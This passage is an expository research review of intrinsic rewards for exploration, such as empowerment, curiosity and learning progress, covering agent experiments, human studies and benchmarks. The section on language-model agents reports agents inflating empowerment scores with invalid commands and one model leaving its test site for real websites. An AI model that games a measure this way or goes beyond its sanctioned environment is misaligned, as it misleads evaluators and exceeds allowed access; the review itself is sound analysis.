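In the main tests, one robot had to lift a box, a cylinder or a sphere, and another had to lift a box. The robots received the task reward only when the object was above a certain height. Without an intrinsic reward, the first robot learned almost nothing. In all four tests, the empowerment method learned faster than two curiosity methods, one rewarding prediction error and the other rewarding disagreement among several models. Its lead was largest with the cylinder and the sphere, which roll away when the arm hits them. It was also the only method that learned to pick the cylinder up from above. Agents trained on prediction error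 knocked the cylinder over first and then gripped it from the side.

Another test compared empowerment with hindsight experience replay on a task where the robot had to move an object to a target position. Hindsight experience replay learns from failed attempts by treating wherever the object ended up as the goal. It improved faster than empowerment but levelled off at a success rate of about 50%. Half the targets were on the table, so the robot could reach them by pushing the object. Three of the ten runs with empowerment also learned to lift the object and succeeded almost every time.

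These results support adding empowerment to surprise, but Dai and colleagues did not test empowerment alone, and the difficulty with early data suggests it would have failed. Someone also had to specify which parts of the state belonged to the object. The curiosity methods received the same information, so it doesn't explain the difference between the methods, but a robot in an unfamiliar place would have to work it out for itself.

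### An alarm the agent can inspect or ignore

A reward can lead to poor exploration because the agent fails to learn the best policy for it, or because the best policy doesn't explore. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) studies the second possibility by working out exactly what the best policies do.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on but never shows this. From then on, each button press produces a digit that the agent chooses and a random colour. The agent knows this rule from the start, so playing teaches it nothing. It can hear the alarm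 whichever option it chooses.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether an agent could use the record from one to fake the record from the other, without knowing when or whether the alarm will ring. An agent that inspected can fake a record of play by copying the alarm signals it heard and making up the digits and colours from the known rule. An agent that played can't fake the inspection result, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. Any method of guessing will be wrong at least half the time in some possible world. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration than playing.

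An agent that maximises empowerment plays rather than inspects. While the display is on, the agent controls which of two digits appears, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every display step. It is zero at the alarm steps in between, because the agent can't affect the alarm. Playing therefore averages half a bit per step, while inspecting gives no empowerment after the start. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest long-run average empowerment skips inspection, whatever the horizon, and that discounting doesn't change this. A surprise-seeking agent also plays, but for the random colour rather than the digit.

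Information gain depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. Suppose the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the alarm will never ring, a 25% chance that it will ring at the first opportunity, 12.5% at the second, and so on. Its total uncertainty is 2 bits.

| Information gained, in bits | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| By the first alarm step | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| In total, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
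| In total, without discounting | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With any discounting, the best policy always inspects, because inspecting gives the answer immediately. Without discounting, every policy earns the same 2 bits. An agent that plays eventually hears the alarm if it rings, and if the alarm never rings, each silent step makes the agent more confident that it won't. The agent's average uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although it can't be sure of the answer at any particular time.

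The tie depends on having infinitely many possible alarm times. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a strictly better explorer always has higher total information gain, even without discounting.

Some other measures of belief change don't have this guarantee. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time without ever learning the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first choice and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first choice earns only 1.875 and the second earns 3. An agent rewarded for how much its beliefs change may therefore prefer a series of small discoveries to one larger one.

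### Skill learning and compression progress in the same framework

Viteri and colleagues tested DIAYN, which rewards skills that are easy to tell apart, in a world with one unknown bit. The agent has two skills and three possible first actions. One action reveals the bit, and the other two lead to easily recognised states that reveal nothing. The skills are fully distinguishable only if they never share a first action, so at most one of them can reveal the bit. An agent that picks its skill at random therefore learns the bit at most half the time, and it can satisfy the objective equally well with two skills that never reveal it.

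Compression progress, the reward for finding a shorter description of past data, has a different weakness: it can fail to distinguish learning about the world from observing noise. For example, an agent might choose between two buttons, one that reveals an unknown bit about the world and one that shows the result of a coin toss. Every later observation repeats the first. A compressor that hasn't been told which button is which gets the same kind of data from both, so swapping the buttons doesn't change the expected reward of any policy. If the best policy starts with the left button, it is still a best policy when the left button shows the coin toss.

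This result is narrower than the one for empowerment. It shows that one of the best policies fails under one arrangement of the buttons, but other policies may score equally well and also reveal the bit. The agent seeking information gain would choose correctly, but only because it knows which button is informative. The compressor might score the buttons differently if it had the same knowledge, but Viteri and colleagues leave that case open.

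Viteri and colleagues calculated these results as exact optima from known probabilities, without training any agents. A learning agent may never reach the optimum, and may pick up useful evidence while it is still trying things at random. The empowerment result also assumes that the agent fixes its actions in advance and counts only the last sensor reading. More fundamentally, Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by the evidence it collects, whereas empowerment measures control. In the alarm environment, knowing the answer doesn't help the agent control anything, so an agent maximizing empowerment loses nothing by not learning it.

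### Whether reducing uncertainty already raises empowerment

Knowledge often helps with control, and Wilson and colleagues argue that this makes a separate reward for empowerment unnecessary. They use active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent chooses actions that are likely to produce observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about hidden states. They hypothesize that actions that reduce uncertainty lead to states with higher empowerment.

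One example is a small maze with cheese on the left and an electric shock on the right, or the other way round, with equal probability. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it has to stay there.

At the start, the agent expects an even chance of cheese or a shock whether it goes left or right. Those two actions count as one option and visiting the cue is another, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes left or right immediately, its empowerment drops to zero. If it visits the cue first, it gains 1 bit of information. All three actions then have different, predictable results, and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

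The example shows that information can raise empowerment, but it doesn't show an agent gaining more control by learning, because Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand. The result also depends on how they defined the observations. In the standard software version of this maze, the agent also sees its own position, so left and right look different from the start. Empowerment is then already at its maximum, and the cue can't raise it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring empowerment only over observations that the agent has a preference about.

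A weaker version of the claim holds in general. If an agent gets accurate information without changing anything else, its empowerment can't fall on average. Suppose the agent in the room thinks there is a 50% chance that the dial is disconnected and its display shows random numbers. Its empowerment is then 0.78 bits, the same as with the faulty dial. If it finds out the truth, its empowerment either rises to 3 bits or falls to zero, with equal probability, for an average of 1.5 bits.

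The general hypothesis fails in two ways. First, information about things the agent can't affect doesn't change its empowerment, as with the film. Second, the action that provides the information may itself reduce control. In the alarm environment, inspecting gives the agent 1 bit of information but turns off the only thing it could control. An agent that seeks information therefore inspects, while one that seeks empowerment plays, so neither objective can replace the other.

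The two can still produce similar behaviour. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tested both kinds of agent in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Every step used energy, an agent that ran out could no longer move, and an agent had to visit a source to find out whether it had food. Both agents settled near one source. A third agent, which sought to keep its future actions as varied as possible, travelled back and forth between the two sources.

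The two agents behaved similarly for different reasons. The active-inference agent had a built-in preference against running out of energy, and staying by the food also kept it well informed. The empowerment-seeking agent had no such preference, but it would have lost all control if its energy ran out. It also looked only five steps ahead, and the other food source was eight steps away.

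## Do people follow learning progress or empowerment?

Psychologists have to infer people's objectives from their behavior, because they can't set a person's reward the way a programmer sets an agent's. They usually let people choose freely, calculate how much learning progress, novelty or empowerment each option offered at that moment, and find the weights that best predict the choices. A positive weight on learning progress means that people tended to choose options where they were making progress, though they may have wanted something else that usually accompanies it.

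### Learnable and unlearnable monsters

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game about four families of monsters. On each of 250 turns, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out the answer. In the easiest family, one feature varied and determined the food. In the second, two features varied but only one determined the food, and in the third, the combination of the two did. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

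The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. This group spent 37% of its turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 players, who could do as they liked, spent 23% of their turns on the random family and 33% on the easiest.

To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family $i$ a value:

$$U_i = w_{\mathrm{PC}}\,\mathrm{PC}_i + w_{\mathrm{LP}}\,\mathrm{LP}_i$$

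$\mathrm{PC}$ is the share of correct guesses in the player's last 15 attempts at that family. $\mathrm{LP}$ is learning progress, the absolute difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those attempts. The higher a family's value, the more likely the player is to pick it. Ten and colleagues fitted the two weights to each player separately and compared this model with models that used only one term. After a penalty for the extra weight, the model with both terms fit best for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others.

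Progress therefore helped predict most players' choices, but it did not always attract players. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Many players must have had negative weights, which means they tended to avoid families where their success rate was changing.

Ten and colleagues also compared players who mainly sought progress with players who mainly sought low success rates. All three learnable families were mastered by 64% of the progress-seekers and 35% of the others, who drifted towards the random family after about 80 turns. The researchers conclude that following progress steers people away from what they can't learn. But successful learning could also make people look like progress-seekers. Someone who stays with the third family out of stubbornness and then learns it will show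 progress on the family they keep choosing, so the model will give them a positive weight on progress.

With so few attempts per family, chance alone gives even the random one an average progress score of about 14 percentage points.

### When people leave and where they go next

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) separated the decision to stop an activity from the choice of the next one. In an online game, 55 adults chose one of three cartoon characters, watched it hide behind a long hedge and clicked where they thought it would reappear. They could switch characters at any time and received no reward for good guesses. Each character hid around a favourite spot, but the characters differed in how far they strayed from it and how often it moved.

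The researchers fitted a learning model to the guesses and used it to estimate how much each player's error had fallen since the previous turn. Unlike Ten and colleagues, they counted a growing error as negative progress. When progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds of switching were about 12% lower. The novelty of the current character had no significant effect on switching.

Once people had decided to switch characters, novelty influenced their choice more than expected progress did. A one-standard-deviation advantage in expected progress raised the odds of choosing a character by 27%, while the same advantage in novelty raised them by 139%. The effect of novelty faded during the game.

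Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that people searching for money were drawn to new parts of an environment even when exploring them was unhelpful.

Poli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that offered people 64 games and asked how much they had improved at each. Their answers did not predict which games they played next. People generally moved from easier to harder games and preferred ones they hadn't tried. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be poor at reporting their own progress.

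Their own measure has a different weakness, because it compares only two consecutive turns. Error falls whenever a good guess follows a bad one, even if the player has nothing left to learn about that character. People who simply stay with a character after a good guess would therefore appear to follow progress.

*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) helps to test this explanation with younger players. In the study, 87 children played the same game on a touchscreen, and the analysis included the size of the latest error as a separate factor. Error size had no effect on when children left a character. Expected progress and novelty both helped to predict which character they chose next. Children who improved at the game were less likely to leave a character while they were making progress. The paper describes the same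 pattern in children who did not improve, but the coefficient printed for them has the opposite sign, so that result is unclear.

### Progress before the first success

Someone trying the codes of a combination lock one by one has a success rate of zero until the lock opens, but each code they rule out brings them closer to opening it. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues argue that people track this hidden progress. They asked 175 students to play alchemists who could work on any of six potions. Each potion had one correct recipe out of 12 or 24 possible sequences of ingredients, and the game showed only whether an attempt had worked.

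The researchers measured latent progress by the share of possible recipes that a player had not yet tried. Players preferred unsolved potions with few recipes left to try. In a comparison of five models, the one that combined latent progress with past success best described about 63% of players. A model that used ordinary learning progress instead of latent progress best described about 12%.

The game was a hard test for ordinary progress, which stays at zero until the first success. The game also doesn't separate latent progress from information gain. Trying one of 12 equally likely remaining recipes yields 0.41 bits of information on average, while trying one of three yields 0.92 bits. A player seeking information would also prefer potions with few recipes left, and so would a player who just wanted to solve another potion quickly. None of the five models included information gain.

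### Empowerment in *Little Alchemy 2*

The monster and hedge games can't show whether people seek empowerment, because a player has the same options on every turn whatever they choose. In the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, a player's options grow. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, which players can then use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

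*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) uses records of 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations and received no reward. On average, each player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements.

The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others, including love and ninja, while "alien" leads only to a UFO. Since players don't know the results in advance, two neural networks estimated what a person might expect from the names of the elements. One predicted whether a combination $c$ would work, and the other predicted which element $e$ would result. With $n_e$ as the number of elements that $e$ leads to, the empowerment of a combination is

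$$E(c) = p(\text{works} \mid c)\,\sum_e p(e \mid c)\, n_e$$

A combination that has a 50% chance of working, and is certain to produce a human if it works, scores 41.5, while one that is certain to produce an alien scores 1.

Brändle and colleagues' score is a looser idea than channel capacity, which measures what a player can do from their whole situation. The score belongs to a single element, and it includes products that the player can already make in another way and products that need ingredients the player hasn't found. It is also a count rather than a logarithm. Suppose a player can bring about 50 different outcomes, and that a human would add 83 more and an alien one more. Making the human would raise the player's one-step empowerment by 1.41 bits, and making the alien by 0.03 bits. The human is still the better choice, but its advantage in bits shrinks as the player's other options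 grow.

For each choice, Brändle and colleagues compared the combination the player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. They then estimated how well empowerment and uncertainty predicted which one the player had tried. Uncertainty here is how rarely the player has used an element, so it is close to a novelty bonus.

Paid participants also played two smaller versions of the game. Tiny Alchemy, with 97 players, kept the familiar names and pictures. Tiny Pixels, with 98 players, had the same combinations but scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Vode" and "Froint".

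| Game | Weight on empowerment | Weight on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Little Alchemy 2* | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | −0.05 | 0.09 |

The comparison between the last two games is the strongest part of the study because the researchers changed the game instead of only observing players. When people couldn't guess what an element might lead to, the effect of empowerment disappeared. This shows that players use their knowledge of the world to judge which elements will be useful, but not why they want useful elements.

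The simplest alternative to empowerment is that players just want their combinations to work. Brändle and colleagues tested this by comparing successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failed choices only with other failures. This time they calculated empowerment from the game itself rather than from the networks' guesses. It still predicted choices, but with a weight of only 0.08.

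Even this test can't rule out planning. A player who wants to find as many elements as possible should make a human before an alien, because the human leads to more discoveries. Empowerment would then be a means to finding more elements. It could certainly have been one in Tiny Alchemy, where participants earned 10 cents for each new element, yet they chose much as the unpaid players had. Brändle and colleagues list other strategies that might explain the data, such as setting a goal like making a solar cell. They didn't compare empowerment with learning progress.

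### Children and adults in the same alchemy game

A follow-up, *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024), found that children were less likely than adults to use an empowerment strategy and relied more on uncertainty. The difference shrank with age. A second experiment indicated that children were using a different strategy, rather than just having different ideas about what the elements can make. The paper is a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how large the difference is.

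The finding seems to conflict with *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, in which people of all ages were similarly drawn to new options, but uncertainty about rewards didn't influence children's choices. The two studies may define uncertainty differently. If the follow-up measured it as the 2023 study did, by how rarely a player had used an element, then its result is about novelty and is weak evidence about whether children seek out uncertain rewards.

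### Children, adults and artificial agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used a measure much closer to the original definition of empowerment. They let 26 children aged 8 or older and 24 adults play Crafter, the simplified *Minecraft* from the HERAKLES experiments, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. They also trained artificial agents in the game for a million steps each, some with intrinsic rewards and some with a reward for the game's achievements, such as making a tool. Adults did better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every exploration score.

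From each player's record, the researchers calculated three quantities:

- Entropy was the variety of states the player had visited.
- Information gain was the average novelty of the player's actions, based on how often the player had already tried each action in each state.
- Empowerment was the one-step channel capacity of each state, calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from the results the player had seen, and added up over all states.

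People with more entropy and more empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain had no such relationship with achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy and empowerment may be better guides for designing intrinsic rewards.

How the three quantities were calculated could explain much of this result. Empowerment is a total, so it grows as a player discovers more states. If every state offers 1 bit of control, a player who finds ten states scores 10 bits and one who finds thirty scores 30, even if neither cares about control. Information gain is an average per action, and it falls as actions become familiar. Achievements in Crafter also mark the meaningful changes a player can make, so a player who unlocks more of them has almost by definition experienced more control.

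Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues infer that variety may matter more early in exploration and control may matter more later. But the curves could differ this way without any change in what players want, because entropy grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of states visited, while total empowerment grows in proportion to that number.

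Setting themselves goals may also have helped the children explore. Among the ten whose recordings had enough self-talk to analyse, those who stated goals more often, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

### Machines that make stars

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety by design. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. Dropping a star into a slot produced another star:

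| Machine | Size of the new star | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always the same | 0 bits |
| Matching | Same as the slot | 1.58 bits |
| Random | Unrelated to the slot | 0 bits |

The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for a star smaller than any so far. 46% of children and 81% of adults correctly picked the new slot on the matching machine. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine controlled the size of the stars while their brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Most children and most adults chose the machine that controlled the feature they had to change.

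These tasks show that children can recognise control and use it, but not that they find it rewarding, because the matching machine was the right one for the task. The first study came closer to testing this by having people choose a machine to keep. For work, which meant making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine. For play, only 31% and 59% did, and both groups chose the random machine more often than they had for work. The children's choices for play were spread about evenly over the three machines. An intrinsic reward should matter most in play, so this result counts against empowerment as children's main motive, at least with these machines. Surprise or novelty would better explain the random machine's appeal.

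Some of the best evidence that control is rewarding in itself comes from babies. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which infants could move a mobile by kicking or by turning their heads on a pillow. The infants kept doing so after they had stopped watching the mobile, apart from a brief glance to check that it had moved. They smiled and cooed when they moved the mobile themselves, but not when it moved independently of them. A reward for seeing something new would not explain why they carried on without watching. But because they still glanced at the mobile, they may have been testing whether their movements worked.

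## Does maximising these objectives produce useful behaviour?

An infant who keeps a crib mobile moving may be learning something that will help with later tasks. A robot that did the same for a year would receive empowerment reward throughout, yet it might be no use to anyone. Distinguishing these cases requires a test that doesn't depend on the agent's own reward.

Researchers mostly measure how quickly the agent learns a downstream task, how much of the reachable world it covers, how long it survives, or how much task reward it collects. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world, the empowerment-seeking agent never died but also never left its starting place. Learning speed is closest to what a user would want, though the result depends on which tasks the researcher picks.

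### Why keeping options open might help

The argument for empowerment is that it prepares an agent for goals that nobody has set yet. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze of 100 cells, an agent could reach 11 cells within five steps from the worst position and 46 from the best. Its chance of reaching a randomly chosen cell within five steps is therefore 11% from the worst position and 46% from the best.

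This works because every cell is equally likely to be the goal. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) cite a more general result that also assumes rewards are spread uniformly over states. Under that condition, an agent's influence on its future sets a lower bound on its average reward. But real outcomes differ in value. In a salary negotiation, they note, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

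Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested the argument directly. They calculated the empowerment of every cell in a grid world, trained agents to seek high values, and then trained them further to reach particular goals. A horizon of 32 steps gave nearly every cell the same value, so they added up the values for all horizons, with a weight that shrinks by 5% for each extra step:

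$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathfrak{E}_{k+1}(s), \qquad \lambda = 0.95$$

With five actions, the first three terms add up to 10.0 for a cell in the open and 7.0 for a corner.

The pretrained agents learned their goals faster than agents starting from scratch when both used REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm in the study. The advantage was smaller with an actor-critic method and with DQN, and not clear with PPO, a stronger algorithm. Schneider and colleagues suspect that empowerment steadies learning in a way that PPO already does. But the PPO and DQN agents received images while the others received their position, so the choice of algorithm may not be the only reason the advantage varied. Agents starting from scratch are also a weak comparison, because they had no practice in the grid and their training made no use of the known transition rules from which the researchers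 calculated empowerment. The study included no agents pretrained on novelty or surprise.

### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Song and colleagues asked whether empowerment also tracks ability when language models browse websites and use software tools. They measured what they call effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum in the original definition with the agent's own choices:

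$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I(A;\, S_* \mid s)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the action the agent takes in state $s$, and $S_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. A goalkeeper who could dive either way but always stands still has no effective empowerment. The measure therefore depends on how an agent behaves as well as what its situation allows, which makes it suitable for comparing models on the same website.

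The EELMA estimator turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, then subtracts what the current observation alone predicts, as the earlier method for recorded data does. EELMA receives no information about goals or rewards, although the agents were pursuing goals.

In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, EELMA's empowerment estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. Counting outcomes worked badly when the same position was worded in different ways, with a typical error in the grid of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. Changes that made agents worse at these games usually lowered their empowerment. When agents were not told to reason before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

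The realistic tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Environment | Models compared | Empowerment and task reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | 4 | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | 4 | No clear relationship |
| τ-bench: airline | 3 | Same ranking |
| τ-bench: retail | 3 | Reversed ranking |

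With so few models, one change in rank can alter these results substantially. Across all WebArena domains combined, the correlation was only 0.39, though measures of behavioural diversity had lower correlations, from −0.04 to 0.16.

The exceptions show how an agent can score highly without being useful. In the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models invented invalid commands. Different commands produced different error messages, and this counted as influence. On the Reddit tasks, the Qwen model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its attempts, which gave it access to many more pages, none of which helped with the task. In the shopping tasks, Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page.

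None of these agents was trained to raise its empowerment. The correlations support using empowerment as a rough measure of ability, but an agent rewarded for empowerment might learn to produce error messages on purpose.

### Benchmarks for reward-free pretraining

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test of whether reward-free training helps with later tasks. An agent first controls a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm for 2 million steps without a task. It then has 100,000 steps to learn each of four tasks for that body, such as running or reaching for a target. A score of 100% means it does as well as an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

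The benchmark compared eight methods. Three rewarded prediction error or disagreement among models, two rewarded varied observations, and three learned skills. The best methods scored 40% to 70%, and none of the skill-learning methods came first on any task. When agents received exact readings of their bodies instead of images, training from scratch worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining made no difference or worsened results. None of the methods rewarded learning progress, and the benchmark tested empowerment only through the related idea of skills.

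*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores with images as input, but noted that the environment is almost identical in pretraining and testing. This similarity makes it easier for an agent that learns a model of its world to reuse what it has learned.

Newer skill-learning methods have outscored the others on the same tasks. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods, including its own, SD3, with ten random seeds each. The table gives average scores over the middle half of the runs, for agents that received exact readings.

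| Method | What it encourages during pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SD3 | Skills that visit different states, plus novelty within each skill | 77.4% |
| BeCL | Skills that contrastive learning can tell apart | 75.4% |
| CIC | Varied movements, linked to skills | 75.2% |
| APT | Varied observations, without skills | 67.7% |
| METRA | Travel in the direction chosen by the skill | 61.0% |
| APS | Skills plus varied observations | 43.6% |

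The top three are too close to rank with confidence. SD3 adds a novelty reward and CIC mainly maximises the variety of movements, so their success doesn't show that making skills distinguishable is enough. DIAYN, which relies on distinguishability, helped on all four tasks for the four-legged robot but did worse than no pretraining on all eight tasks for the walker and the arm. On the arm it scored 12 to 21, while agents without pretraining scored 72 to 117.

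The testing procedure may also lower skill learners' scores. It picks a skill at random before training on the task begins, so a method benefits little if only one of its many skills suits the task.

A small change in the starting position can matter more than the choice of objective. Park and colleagues, whose method relabels stored paths, froze each set of skills and trained a second policy to use them to reach random goals. With a simulated humanoid, METRA's success rate fell from 52% when the robot started where it had practised to 4% when it started elsewhere. CSF's fell from 35% to 8%, and their own method's from 83% to 68%. Wide coverage during training also doesn't guarantee that the skills will work later. When they removed the part of their method that hides the robot's position from its policy, a four-legged robot still covered a lot of ground but struggled to reach goals from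 new starting points.

A novelty-seeking agent moves on from places it has already seen, so its final behaviour can also cover much less ground than it explored during training. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) instead measure where the current policy spends its time. In the simplest case, they minimise the sum of the squared shares of time in each state. With four rooms, the sum is 0.25 if the agent divides its time evenly, but 0.94 if it spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others. They report that the resulting policies were better starting points for navigation tasks with rare rewards than those from standard reward-free methods.

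### Four ways to score highly without being useful

Belikov describes three situations in which an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to do anything useful. The arguments are theoretical, and he hasn't yet tested them with trained agents.

An agent that maximises empowerment can get stuck at a toy with many reliable settings. Suppose a dial offers 3 bits of empowerment at every step, and a workshop 20 steps away offers 5 bits, with no empowerment along the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the dial is worth 30 bits of discounted empowerment and going to the workshop is worth about 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 300 bits and going is worth about 409. An agent with the higher discount factor will therefore go to the workshop, but it will then stay there forever, whether or not it makes anything.

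Another agent has a notebook, and whatever it writes stays on the page, so anyone who reads the page later can see every choice it made. If it fills a page with 100 letters chosen at random from an alphabet of 26, the page carries 470 bits of information about its actions. Sensible notes of the same length would score lower because the letters in ordinary words are partly predictable from one another.

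Two agents can also give each other empowerment. One picks one of 1,024 messages at random, and the other repeats it. The first agent's choice determines the reply it receives, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. They then swap roles, and can continue indefinitely with meaningless messages.

Learning progress avoids these traps because the reward stops once the agent has mastered the dial or the exchange. Its weakness is that the world may contain an endless supply of trivial things to learn. The looping film in the earlier example gave the agent 4 bits for every new frame, so a warehouse of such films would keep rewarding it for years, even if nothing in one film helped it understand the next. Compression progress gives no reward for memorising arbitrary frames, but it would still reward an agent for opening Schmidhuber's red boxes, with their easily learned patterns, until the boxes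 ran out.

### Limiting energy

Belikov's remedy for the toy is to make every action use energy. As energy $e_t$ runs low, the agent's movements become weaker and less accurate:

$$a_t^{\text{effective}} = m(e_t)\,a_t + \sigma(e_t)\,\varepsilon_t$$

$m$ shrinks the intended action, and $\sigma$ increases the random noise $\varepsilon_t$. Suppose low energy makes an eight-setting dial jump to a random setting half the time. The agent's empowerment then falls from 3 bits to 0.78, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will recharge before that happens, even if its reward has no term for food.

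The agent can then go straight back to the dial. Belikov himself expects a cycle of finding food, playing and returning to base. This cycle would be useful if survival were the aim, but it doesn't make the play useful. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's empowerment-seeking agent, which already had limited energy, settled beside one food source. Limiting energy could disrupt the exchange of messages, since an agent might save energy by not replying. Energy limits would make a progress-seeking agent pause to recharge, but would not stop it from studying trivia.

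Belikov proposes testing these ideas in a world of predators and prey that also contains a controllable toy, a source of noise and a communication channel. The designer of such a world decides how much energy each action uses, where the food is and what happens when energy runs out. If food appeared only where the agent did useful work, the designer would in effect be supplying a task reward through the environment.

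### Adding a goal to empowerment

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, count only the options that are good enough for a given task. Let $Q(s, a_{1:n})$ be the total task reward the agent can expect if it starts with the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and does its best afterwards. Goal-directed empowerment is

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, A_{1:n})\big] \ge \bar Q_s$$

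where $\bar Q_s$ is the lowest acceptable average. On an open grid with a goal up and to the right, two of the four moves bring the agent closer. An agent that can't afford to waste a step therefore has 1 bit of empowerment instead of 2. The calculation is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with one change: the algorithm also raises the probabilities of sequences with high task value. A weight $\mu$ controls how strongly it does so.

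The agent's policy then combines this restricted empowerment with the value of the task. In a small grid with slightly unreliable moves, the average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits when the task had no weight and fell towards zero as the weight increased. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options, and it left the task unfinished when the task's weight $\mu$ was too low. It stopped at the entrance with $\mu = 0.03$ and one cell inside with 0.04, but reached the goal with 0.17.

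Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that extra options are worth some delay if the goal may change. They compared an agent that took the shortest route through a tunnel with one that took a longer, more open route around it, and moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent on the open route did at least as well and perhaps slightly better. But they counted rewards only after the goal had moved, so the comparison leaves out any time the agent loses on the longer route when the goal doesn't move.

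This remedy gives the agent a reason to leave the toy only because someone has supplied a task reward and chosen its weight. In the experiments, the agent also had complete knowledge of the grid.

### Using people's goals and judgements

Designers can leave trivial goals off a list, but a long list will usually still contain some. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune addressed this problem in their 2023 paper *OMNI* ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"). Their agent chose goals by learning progress, but a language model first judged which ones would still be interesting given what the agent could already do. In Crafter, an agent that can collect two pieces of wood may still make measurable progress at collecting three, then four. Learning progress alone drew the agent towards such variations. With the language model's judgements, it learned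 more of the goals that the researchers considered interesting.

A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC*, also has language models write the code for new environments and tasks, so people no longer have to list the goals in advance. The outside information comes from the human writing the language models were trained on, which contains a lot of evidence about what people find interesting, but an interesting task isn't necessarily useful or safe.

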